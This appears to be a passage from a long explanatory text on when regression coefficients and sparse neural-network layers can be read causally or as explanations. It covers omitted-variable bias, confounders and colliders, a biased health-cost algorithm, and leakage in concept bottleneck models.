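The 1997 study suggested testing for such harm by giving a random selection of doctors access to the model and comparing how their patients do with the patients of the other doctors. This avoids assigning anyone to stay at home. Cooper and colleagues cite a similar controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving clinicians the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming the patients' well-being. Such a trial measures the effect of using the model, whether or not anyone can explain its asthma term.

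## When can a coefficient be read as a cause, and what does a proxy stand for?

The pneumonia records did not include patients' treatment, so the asthma term could not show the effect of asthma itself. Similarly, Lipton notes that flu vaccination can have a positive or negative association with flu risk, depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. Either coefficient may correctly describe the data, but someone deciding whether to get vaccinated needs to know how the vaccine affects that risk.

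### The omitted-variable formula

Lipton gives no numbers, so here are some invented ones, in a population where half the people are vaccinated:

| | Share of the vaccinated | Share of the unvaccinated | Flu risk if vaccinated | Flu risk if unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 30% | 80% | 4% | 5% |
| 65 and over | 70% | 20% | 7% | 8% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 6.1% | 5.6% |

The vaccine lowers the risk of flu by one percentage point in both age groups. Yet vaccinated people as a whole get flu more often, because most of them are old. The coefficient on vaccination is −1 in a regression that includes age and +0.5 in a regression on vaccination alone.

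The gap between the two coefficients follows from a short piece of algebra. Let $y$ be the outcome, $x$ the feature of interest and $z$ the variable that the short model omits. The long model is

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta x + \gamma z + e$$

where the error $e$ has no correlation with $x$ or $z$. Now predict the omitted variable from the feature, $z = c + \delta x + u$, where $u$ has no correlation with $x$. Substituting this into the long model gives

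$$y = (\beta_0 + \gamma c) + (\beta + \gamma\delta)\,x + (\gamma u + e)$$

The last bracket has no correlation with $x$, so least squares on $x$ alone finds the coefficient

$$\text{short coefficient} = \beta + \gamma\delta$$

In the flu example, $\beta$ is −1 and being old adds $\gamma = 3$ points of risk. Old people make up 70 per cent of the vaccinated and 20 per cent of the unvaccinated, so $\delta = 0.5$. The short coefficient is therefore −1 + 3 × 0.5 = +0.5.

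This derivation uses no causal assumptions. The formula gives the difference between the two coefficients for any three variables, but it doesn't determine which coefficient is the effect of $x$. That depends on how the omitted variable is causally related to the other two.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Age is a confounder, because it influences both vaccination and flu:

$$\text{vaccination} \leftarrow \text{age} \rightarrow \text{flu}$$

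Adding a confounder to the model removes the association it created, so here the long coefficient of −1 is the right one.

A mediator lies on the path from the feature to the outcome. The vaccine works by raising the level of antibodies:

$$\text{vaccination} \rightarrow \text{antibodies} \rightarrow \text{flu}$$

Suppose the vaccine adds two units of antibodies, each unit lowers the risk by half a point, and the vaccine does nothing else. The coefficient on vaccination is 0 if the model includes antibodies and 0 + (−0.5 × 2) = −1 if it leaves them out. Here, −1 is the right coefficient for a person considering the vaccine. The coefficient of 0 is the effect vaccination would have if it could not change antibodies.

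A collider is a common effect of the feature and the outcome. Both flu and a recent injection can cause a fever:

$$\text{vaccination} \rightarrow \text{fever} \leftarrow \text{flu}$$

A vaccine that doesn't work at all can look protective in a regression that includes fever. Suppose 100 of 1,000 vaccinated people and 100 of 1,000 unvaccinated people have flu, and everyone with flu has a fever. Another 300 vaccinated people have a fever without flu, many of them because of the injection, as do 100 unvaccinated people. Among people with a fever, 25 per cent of the vaccinated have flu, compared with 50 per cent of the unvaccinated. A regression of flu on vaccination and fever therefore gives vaccination a coefficient of −7 percentage points.

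| Added variable | Role | Coefficient without it | Coefficient with it | True total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | confounder | +0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Antibodies | mediator | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Fever | collider | 0 | −7 | 0 |

Restricting the data to certain cases can distort a coefficient in the same way as adding a collider to the model. Selective admission could have made asthma look protective in this way. A collider also explains the weight on the heartbeat channel in the section on suppressors. The brain signal and the heartbeat both affect the first channel, so they become associated once that channel is in the model.

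The common advice to control for as much as possible is therefore wrong, and the data alone can't show which variables to control for. The figures in the age table would be the same if vaccination made people older, but we reject that explanation because of what we know about ageing. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) notes that many causal models could have produced the same dataset, so a modeller also needs experiments and expert knowledge.

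### Why predictive value is the wrong test for a control

A lasso selects variables by how much they help prediction. Someone estimating an effect should instead worry about the bias from omitting a variable, $\gamma\delta$, which can be large even when the variable adds very little to prediction.

Suppose a treatment has no effect on an outcome, and all variables are standardised. One possible control, the confounder $z$, has a coefficient of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the treatment. The other, $w$, has a coefficient of 0.3 and no correlation with the treatment or $z$. Dropping $w$ reduces the explained variance in the outcome by 9 percentage points and leaves the treatment's coefficient at its true value of 0. Dropping $z$ reduces the explained variance by 0.2 percentage points, because the treatment can predict most of what $z$ predicted, but the treatment's coefficient rises to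 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Anyone choosing between the controls by predictive accuracy would keep $w$ and drop $z$.

Even with 1,000 cases, a conventional significance test would drop $z$ in about 70 per cent of samples. In those samples, the treatment's coefficient would average 0.09 with a standard error of 0.03, so the analyst would usually report a clear effect even though the treatment has none. *Supplementary Appendix for "Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls"* (Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen, 2013) analyses a similar case with one control, where the lasso behaves like a conservative version of that test.

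Their solution is to select controls twice. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012), in *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls*, describe three steps:

1. Run a lasso that predicts the treatment from the possible controls.
2. Run another lasso that predicts the outcome from the possible controls.
3. Fit ordinary least squares to the outcome, using the treatment and every control that either lasso selected.

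In the example, the first lasso selects $z$ and the second selects $w$. Double selection can still miss a control that is weakly related to both the treatment and the outcome, but the resulting error is small because it is the product of those two weak relationships. If each is 0.05, the error is 0.0025.

In a simulation with 10,000 repetitions, the estimates from selecting controls on the outcome alone had two peaks, while those from double selection closely followed a bell curve, which the usual confidence intervals assume. Double selection also works when there are more possible controls than cases, provided that a fairly small number of the controls is enough to remove nearly all the confounding.

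Belloni and colleagues applied double selection to Donohue and Levitt's well-known claim that abortion reduced crime in US states. The original study used eight controls. Double selection chose eight to fourteen, depending on the type of crime, and the most important was each state's initial abortion rate. With these controls, the estimate was too imprecise to separate the effect of abortion from the effects of other lasting differences between states.

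Double selection can adjust only for variables on its list of candidates, so it can't adjust for a confounder that nobody measured. It also doesn't distinguish mediators from confounders. The first lasso would select antibodies, for example, because they are strongly associated with vaccination. An analyst has to remove mediators from the list beforehand.

### Why one model rarely gives several effects

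Double selection is designed to estimate only the treatment's coefficient, though the final model may have a dozen coefficients. Readers tend to interpret the others as they would the treatment's. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) named this mistake after the table where medical papers usually list all of a model's coefficients together.

The flu model with vaccination and age shows the problem even though it contains no error. Its coefficient on vaccination, −1, is the total effect of the vaccine. Its coefficient on old age, 3, is a direct effect, because it compares people with the same vaccination status and so excludes whatever age does through vaccination. Old people's flu risk is only about 2.5 points higher than other people's, because they get vaccinated more often and the vaccine protects them. DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy* uses the same kind of case, with one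 feature of interest and one confounder, to warn against reading the confounder's coefficient as its effect.

In Westreich and Greenland's main example, a model predicts the ten-year risk of stroke from HIV infection, smoking and age. In their diagram, age affects smoking, HIV and stroke; smoking affects HIV and stroke; and HIV affects stroke. The coefficient on HIV is then a total effect. The coefficient on smoking leaves out the harm smoking does by making HIV infection more likely, and the coefficient on age leaves out the effects of age through smoking and HIV.

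Suppose an unmeasured factor, such as stress, affects only smoking and stroke. The coefficient on HIV is still correct, since stress is connected to HIV only through smoking, which is in the model. But the coefficient on smoking now includes part of the effect of stress. The coefficient on age is also biased, because age and stress both influence smoking, which makes smoking a collider between them. If both make people smoke more, then of two people who smoke equally, the younger one is probably under more stress. The age coefficient compares people who smoke equally, so it picks up part of the effect of stress, even though age and stress are unrelated in the population.

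Smoking has to stay in the model because the HIV coefficient would be biased without it. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that every variable in a model gets the same set of adjustments, and a set that suits one variable can be wrong for another. Westreich and Greenland recommend fitting separate models for separate effects and stating whether each estimate is a total or a direct effect.

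*Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, goes further and holds that the coefficients of the controls have no substantive meaning for estimating the effect and aren't worth reporting. This advice is safe but stricter than necessary, because in the diagram without stress, the coefficients on smoking and age are valid direct effects that a researcher might want.

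People like a sparse model with three terms because they can see all three coefficients at once, but seeing them side by side encourages the mistake of reading each one as its feature's total effect. A doctor who wants the total effects of three features will usually need three models, each with its own controls.

### Features that record how much care people seek

So far each feature has measured what its name suggests. A proxy stands in for an unmeasured variable, and its coefficient depends on that variable.

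In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) used hospital records to predict strokes among emergency patients. An earlier stroke and a history of heart disease were strong predictors, as doctors would expect, but so were accidental injuries, abnormal breast findings, sinusitis and screening for colon cancer. It's hard to see how screening could cause a stroke. They suggest that these features reflect how readily people seek medical care. The records contain a stroke only if the patient went to a hospital and a doctor diagnosed it, and someone who sees a doctor about sinusitis is more likely to see one about a mild stroke.

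If a lasso kept colon cancer screening as a predictor of stroke, the formula would have a clearly named feature with a positive coefficient, and it might predict recorded strokes well. But using it to direct care would give more medical attention to people who already get plenty, and less to people who stay at home with their symptoms.

A model that includes several proxies for the same thing is also easy to misread. Researchers often measure social position by overlapping indicators, such as education and income, and put them all in one model. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* points out that each coefficient then describes only what is unique to its indicator. No coefficient represents what the indicators share, which may be the core of social position. A reader who adds up the "independent effects" could conclude that social position hardly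 matters when it matters a great deal.

### When cost stands for need

The outcome can also be a proxy. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial score that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The score was supposed to measure patients' health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict medical costs.

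The team obtained the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients treated at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol the others above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

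The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost \$5,147 a year and White patients \$4,995. But Black patients cost about \$1,800 less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss possible reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because less money was spent on equally sick Black patients, an accurate prediction of cost had to underestimate their needs.

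To estimate the size of this effect, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at that threshold. The share of Black patients in the programme rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation relies on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be, so it probably overstates what a real algorithm could achieve. The team also trained new models on the same kinds of inputs. When the model predicted cost, 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group was Black, and when it predicted chronic conditions, the share was 26.7 per cent. The second model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of total costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the first model.

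Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3 per cent if the programme had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

A sparse formula with three familiar features would have had the same bias if its developers had fitted it to cost. Its coefficients would be easy to read, but each would describe how a feature relates to predicted cost. A reader could notice the problem only by asking what the formula predicts.

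### Removing race does not remove its influence

The developers of the cost score left race out of the inputs. The omitted-variable formula shows why this may not make a model fair, though people often hope it will.

A hypothetical firm pays members of one ethnic group \$4,000 less than equally qualified colleagues, regardless of where they live. In the north side of town, 80 per cent of its employees belong to the group, compared with 20 per cent elsewhere. A model of pay with both features gives group membership a coefficient of −4,000 and the north side a coefficient of 0. If an analyst removes group membership, the coefficient on the north side becomes −4,000 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −2,400. With no ethnic feature in the model, a reader may think that the firm pays people less for living in the north. If the firm used this model to set salaries, it would also underpay people from the north side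 who don't belong to the group.

Removing the features correlated with a sensitive attribute, as well as the attribute itself, soon leaves very little. In Kusner and Loftus's example, an algorithm used by a judge for parole decisions might exclude ethnic origin but keep the number of previous offences. That number can reflect racial bias in policing, and innocent people sometimes plead guilty to reduce their sentence. Rudin's short alternative to COMPAS also uses past offences, and its rules don't show how much the count depends on a person's behaviour and how much on where the police patrol.

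### What would justify a causal reading?

An analyst with only observational data has to assume a causal diagram. In that diagram, the controls must block every path from the feature to the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the feature, and they must not include any of the feature's own effects. This is called the back-door criterion. In the flu example, age satisfies it if nothing else influences both vaccination and flu. Other people can criticize the diagram, and analysts can partly test it. *Reflection on modern methods* notes that a diagram implies that certain variables are statistically independent, which analysts can check in the data. They can also estimate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to change the result.

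An experiment needs fewer assumptions. If a coin toss decides who gets the vaccine, the two groups have the same share of old people on average. Then $\delta = 0$, and the coefficient on vaccination is −1 whether or not the model includes age. This doesn't help with the other coefficients, such as the one on age, because those features weren't randomised. Some features are hard to randomise in a meaningful way. Kusner and Loftus describe sending doctors two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. This test can detect a reaction to the name, but they warn that it may underestimate discrimination, which involves much more than names.

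Sometimes events outside the researcher's control come close to random assignment. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) uses a natural experiment in which emergency departments test more patients for heart attacks on some shifts than on others. If similar patients arrive on both kinds of shift, comparing their outcomes shows the effect of testing. The results support the paper's conclusion that doctors test some patients too much and others too little. One suggested reason is that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain.

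### When is prediction enough?

Many people use sparse models to predict who will get flu, repay a loan or need a hospital bed, and don't want to know about causes. A clinic ordering flu medicine can use the model in which vaccination has a coefficient of +0.5. If the clinic doesn't know its patients' ages, vaccination status is useful because vaccinated patients are more likely to be old. Changing the coefficient to −1 without adding age would make the forecasts worse.

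This is a good reply when the recorded outcome is the one that matters, the features will keep their present relationship to it, and the decision doesn't depend on how an action changes the outcome. The clinic's order meets these conditions, since buying medicine doesn't affect who gets flu.

The health-cost score's recorded outcome was cost, but its users cared about need. Even a perfect measure of need might not have been enough, because the programme's purpose was to help the patients who would benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues describe finding those patients as a causal problem, which health systems turn into a prediction problem by assuming that the sickest patients benefit most. The assumption is plausible, but someone could be very ill and gain nothing from an extra appointment. A model's accuracy in predicting illness doesn't measure how often that happens.

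People may also change their features in response to the formula. In Lipton's example, borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as much as before. This raises their scores without making them better able to repay. Even a lender who only wanted predictions then has a causal problem, because the ratio predicts repayment less well once borrowers manipulate it.

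## Does a sparse final layer make a neural network readable?

In most of the examples so far, people chose and named the features. A neural network that classifies photographs instead computes its own unnamed features from the pixels. The last step of most such networks is a linear formula, so researchers have tried to make that step sparse and read it like any other short model.

### The two parts of the network

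A typical image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers $f_1, \dots, f_p$ through many layers of computation. The decision layer then gives each class $c$ a score and picks the class with the highest one:

$$\text{score}_c = b_c + w_{c1}f_1 + \dots + w_{cp}f_p$$

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) left the feature-computing layers unchanged and refitted the final decision layer with few nonzero weights. Their main example was ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features, so its original, dense decision layer has about two million weights.

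The team standardised the features and trained a final layer with an elastic net penalty to predict the class from them. They varied the strength of the penalty to get a series of layers, from one that used no features to one that used them all, and chose the sparsest whose accuracy was within 5 per cent of the best. That layer used about 20 to 30 features per class, and accuracy fell only from 74.0 to 72.2 per cent.

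Each class now has 20 to 30 weights to examine instead of 2,048. But the extractor is unchanged and has about 23 million parameters, roughly a thousand times the number of nonzero weights in the sparse layer. A single term such as $0.4f_{812}$ therefore resembles the one-term formula in the section on opaque features, except that $f_{812}$ is computed from about 150,000 pixel values instead of thirty inputs, and the function is far more complicated than a weighted sum.

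### What the few features achieve

Wong and colleagues tested whether one could keep the dense layer and look only at its largest weights. They measured accuracy with only the most heavily weighted features, and then with only the others. They used the top ten features for images and the top five for film reviews, where the features came from BERT, a language model.

| Task | Layer | All features | Top features only | All the others |
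|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Ten kinds of place | dense | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Ten kinds of place | sparse | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |
| Positive or negative review | dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Positive or negative review | sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

The two layers differ most on the reviews. The dense layer's top five features alone do little better than chance, and removing them barely lowers its accuracy, so a list of them would be a very poor explanation of its predictions. The sparse layer's accuracy comes entirely from its top five. On the ten kinds of place, however, the sparse layer was almost six points less accurate than the dense one.

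The last column also shows how much the features overlap. Other features can replace the top ones, as with the seventy breast cancer genes. The sparse layer is therefore a new model built from one set of features that works, and its weights don't show which features the original network relied on.

### Guessing the model's choice

Wong and colleagues then tested whether people understood the sparse layer better. They hired untrained annotators online and showed them pictures of five randomly chosen features that a layer used for some class, with their weights, but didn't name the class. The annotators then picked which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that class, whether or not it belonged there.

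Over 1,000 tasks, the annotators guessed the model's choice 63.0 per cent of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6 per cent with the dense one, where chance was 33.3 per cent. This is good evidence that sparsity makes a network easier to simulate, at least roughly, though annotators were still wrong more than a third of the time with the sparse layer. Part of the gap is expected, because five features are about a fifth of what the sparse layer uses for a class and a tiny part of what the dense layer uses.

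The pictures came from feature visualisation, which searches for an image that activates a feature as strongly as possible. These images are often hard to make out for standard networks, so the paper's main examples come from adversarially trained networks, which are trained to resist small, deliberate changes to an image and whose features look more familiar to people. Such a network is less accurate, scoring 61.2 per cent on ImageNet with the dense layer, 60.0 per cent with the sparse one and only 45.8 per cent with its top ten features alone. The clearest pictures therefore don't come from the network that reached 72.2 per cent.

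For text, the team made word clouds with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one case. In both settings, people learned what a feature meant from a second explanation tool, which sparsity does not make more reliable.

### A fault in a debiased model

The method did lead to a real discovery about how debiasing changed a model. Toxic-BERT, which flags abusive comments, treated words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of abuse. Developers trained another version, Debiased-BERT, to correct this. Wong and colleagues gave both models sparse decision layers and examined the word clouds. In Toxic-BERT, identity words made up 27 per cent of the clouds for features that indicate toxicity. In Debiased-BERT, they had disappeared from those clouds but made up 43 per cent of the clouds for features that count *against* toxicity.

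To check this, the team took toxic sentences that the sparse version of Debiased-BERT had labelled correctly and added the word "christianity" to the end. The prediction flipped to non-toxic in 74.4 per cent of cases. The original dense version also classed 62.2 per cent of the altered sentences as non-toxic, though it may have classed some of them that way without the extra word. In the paper's three printed examples, the score fell by only 0.03 to 0.06, from just above the threshold to just below it, so the high flip rate doesn't necessarily mean that the word had a large effect on the score.

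This result doesn't depend on the word clouds being accurate, because the team changed real sentences and watched the output. The sparse layer helped them decide which changes to try, and it was also useful for examining individual mistakes. In over 30 per cent of the sparse ImageNet layer's errors, setting a single feature to zero corrected the prediction. When annotators saw a picture of the top feature for the wrongly predicted class, they said it matched the photograph in 71 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for a random feature.

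A list of features that is right most of the time is useful to a developer looking for faults, because she can test it. Someone given the same list as the reason for a decision usually can't test it.

### Concept bottleneck models

Another way to deal with unnamed features is to train the network to produce named ones. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied networks that first predict a set of concepts that people have defined, and then predict the outcome from those concept scores alone:

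$$\text{image} \rightarrow \text{concept scores} \rightarrow \text{outcome}$$

For knee x-rays, the outcome was the severity of arthritis, and the ten concepts were signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs. For photographs of birds, the outcome was one of 200 species, and the 112 concepts were attributes such as wing colour. The training data included the correct concepts and outcomes.

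There are three ways to train such a model. Independent training fits the two steps separately, with the true concepts as inputs to the second. Sequential training fits the first step, then fits the second with the first step's scores as inputs. Joint training fits both at once and penalises errors in both the concepts and the outcome.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy much. On the x-rays, graded from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.42 for the joint model and 0.44 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the joint model was wrong 19.9 per cent of the time, the other two bottleneck models about 24 per cent, and the ordinary network 17.5 per cent.

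A user can also correct the model's concept scores. If the model detects a bone spur that the radiologist recognises as a flaw in the image, she can change that score and get a new prediction. When Koh and colleagues simulated this by supplying the true values of two concepts for each x-ray, the error fell to about 0.3. They stress that such a correction changes the concept's value in the model, not the patient's condition.

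A concept bottleneck with a sparse linear layer on top makes predictions from a few scores with plain names. It is readable only if each score contains what its name suggests and nothing else.

### Concept leakage

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that a concept score can contain information about more than its concept. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives and were half odd and half even. The true answer to both was always no, so the concepts couldn't help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network that received only the two scores correctly classified 69 per cent of the digits as odd or even, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

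The scores were informative because some were lower than others. Suppose an image of a 9 scores 0.03 on "is a 4" and an image of a 0 scores 0.001. A person reads both as "no", but the next layer can use the difference. This is concept leakage, where a concept's score carries information about the image beyond whether the concept is present. It happened here even though the team had trained the concepts without using the outcome.

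Joint training encourages leakage, because any extra information in the scores that helps predict the outcome reduces the total error. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee models with one concept each. Models given the concept's true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models, which had to estimate the concept from the x-ray, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, nearly as low as with all ten concepts, so their single scores must have carried other information about the knee. The independently trained models had errors close to those of the models given the true values.

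Leakage is hard to avoid when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the outcome was whether at least two of three independent facts were true, and the model had concepts for only two of them. If those two are both true or both false, they determine the outcome. Otherwise it depends on the third, which is equally likely to be true or false, so a model using only the true values of its two concepts can reach at most 75 per cent accuracy. The jointly trained model exceeded 90 per cent.

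Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe what this could mean in a hospital. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept records that, so the model may learn to store this information in the grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

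The obvious remedy is to round every score to yes or no. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) reports that this substantially lowered the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model on bird photographs. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from leakage, but some may have been legitimate, since a score of 0.6 can also reflect uncertainty about a blurred wing. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if the full scores predict much better than the rounded ones, the list of concepts probably needs revision.

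### Random concepts

Scores can carry so much extra information that the concepts may not need to mean anything. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this by replacing the concepts with random ones. Each concept was a random dividing line through the space of possible images, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with full scores |
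|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% |
| 10 | 73% | 83% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |

A small example with linear concepts shows why this works. Suppose an extractor computes two features, and somebody defines two "concepts" with weights drawn at random:

$$c_1 = f_1 + 2f_2, \qquad c_2 = 3f_1 - f_2$$

Then $f_1 = (c_1 + 2c_2)/7$ and $f_2 = (3c_1 - c_2)/7$, so a final layer can recover both features and compute any formula it could have computed from them directly. Naming the concepts "striped" and "has a long beak" doesn't change the predictions.

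Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove the general result. Let the extractor have $d$ features, let $w$ be the weights of any linear formula in them, and let $\lambda_{\max}$ be the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. With $k$ random concepts, the best imitation of that formula has an expected squared error of at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad \text{and } 0 \text{ for } k \ge d$$

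High accuracy with many concepts is therefore no evidence that their names are right. Srivastava and colleagues propose limiting how many concepts each class uses. They divide the number of nonzero weights in the final layer by the number of classes, and recommend comparing models at an average of five. The label-free model is an earlier method that gets its concepts from a language model and scores them with CLIP, which matches images to text. The team's own method, VLG-CBM, uses an object detector to check which concepts appear in each training image. These are some of their results at an average of five weights per class.

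| Photographs and feature extractor | Random concepts | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten everyday classes), CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

Under the limit, the random concepts perform poorly in the first three rows, but in the last row they beat the label-free model and come within seven points of VLG-CBM. This is probably because the ResNet-18 features already separate the species well, so the final layer can find five useful combinations among 512 random ones. A limit of five reduces leakage but doesn't guarantee that the five concept names are accurate.

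A sparse final layer does make the list of reasons for a decision nearly complete. Deleting all but the five largest weights for each bird species changed 0.12 per cent of VLG-CBM's decisions, compared with 49 to 98 per cent for three methods that don't limit the number of weights. VLG-CBM's result follows almost by design, because it had only five weights per species on average to begin with. But the other methods' results confirm that showing only the top five reasons of a denser model can be very misleading.

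Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied a stricter test to VLG-CBM. They used artificial images of 36 kinds of object, such as a red striped square, so they knew the true concepts and the correct rule for combining them. VLG-CBM's learned final layer classified almost every image correctly. When they replaced that layer with the correct rule and kept the same concept scores, accuracy fell to 4 per cent, barely above the 3 per cent expected by chance. The learned layer's accuracy therefore relied on scores that didn't measure the concepts they were named after.

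Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute this failure to the object detector, which had learned from natural photographs and struggled with plain shapes on a white background. VLG-CBM may do much better on birds. The label-free model did better even on these shapes, scoring 54 or 78 per cent under the correct rule, depending on which network labelled the concepts. But the learned final layers were at least 99 per cent accurate in all these cases, so a user who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

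### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage directly. For each concept, they compare how much its score reveals about the outcome with how much the true concept reveals:

$$\text{leakage}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the score, $c_i$ the true concept and $y$ the outcome. $I$ is mutual information, or how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the outcome. Suppose the true concept gives no information about whether a digit is odd, but its score lets us classify 69 per cent of odd digits and 69 per cent of even digits correctly. If the score gives no other information about the outcome, its leakage is about 0.11. A second measure makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts.

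Ordinary accuracy can fail to reveal even severe leakage. On one dataset of simple three-dimensional shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two models that both predicted every concept and outcome correctly. When they then gave each model's final layer the true concept values, one did as well as a layer trained on those values from the start, and the other did 67 percentage points worse. The leakage measure distinguished the two models, and across eight datasets its correlation with this kind of drop in performance ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

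*CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for concept models, has adopted the measure, but a low value can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.002 for another design, but the second model's leakage is so low only because it predicts the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts. The measure also requires the true concepts, and people often build label-free models because they don't have them.

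Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage comes from a flaw in the training goal. Standard training requires a score to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information, in the worst case the whole image. They add a penalty that, for a yes-or-no concept, pulls the score towards 3 whenever the concept is present and −3 whenever it is absent, so the score can carry little other information. If the concepts can't fully determine the outcome, removing leakage should also reduce accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) similarly argues that when a model's final step can use information from outside the concepts, blocking that information can make predictions substantially worse.

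### Sparse layers on newer networks

Recent work has made the final layer very small without losing much accuracy. *AnyBottle* (2026) selects a small set of concepts to imitate a black-box image classifier. It matched the classifier's accuracy on most of the six datasets tested. On three of them, 27 or fewer concepts were enough to reach 90 per cent of its full accuracy.

A sparse layer can still give long explanations. *ConceptTree* (2026) compares two ways to choose a robot's next action from the same concepts, a decision tree and a sparse linear layer. The linear layer had 95 to 152 nonzero weights in total, or about 15 to 17 per action. The paper argues that a tree is easier to check step by step because each decision uses only the concepts along one path.

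*DINO-QPM* (2026) has one of the simplest final layers so far. It classifies images with features from DINO, a large pretrained vision network, and gives each class exactly five features, each with a weight of 1. In one example, two classes share four of their five features, so a reader can see which features separate them. But a layer of zeros and ones can't reshape DINO's features into useful ones, so the model adds a learned step before it. The final formula is very short partly because this opaque step transforms the features first.

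## Do the labels on learned features say what the features compute?

Even a sparse final layer is only a list of weights on numbered features until somebody works out what the features respond to. Suppose the layer's score for "zebra" is 0.4 times feature 812, labelled "stripes", plus 0.3 times feature 77, labelled "grass". Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the claim that the network recognises zebras by their stripes depends on whether feature 812 actually responds to stripes.

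### How people make and test a label

The simplest way to label a feature is to run the network on a large collection of images or texts, sort them by how strongly they activate the feature, and look for something the top ten have in common. Wong and colleagues instead used feature visualisation, which produces an artificial image, and LIME, which produced their word clouds. The fastest method is to show the top-activating texts to a language model and ask for a description.

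All four can mislead. The top ten examples don't show what happens at moderate activations. LIME can give weight to a suppressor, so a word can be prominent in a word cloud even if texts containing it activate the feature no more than other texts do.

To test a label, researchers use it to predict the feature's activation on new inputs. If a feature labeled "days of the week" is active in 64 of 100 sentences that name a day, the label has a precision of 0.64. If 50 of 100 sentences that activate the feature name a day, its recall is 0.50. Researchers can also change the activation inside the network and check whether the output changes as the label implies. A label that predicts activations well can still fail this second test, because a network may compute something that it never uses.

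### One neuron with three meanings

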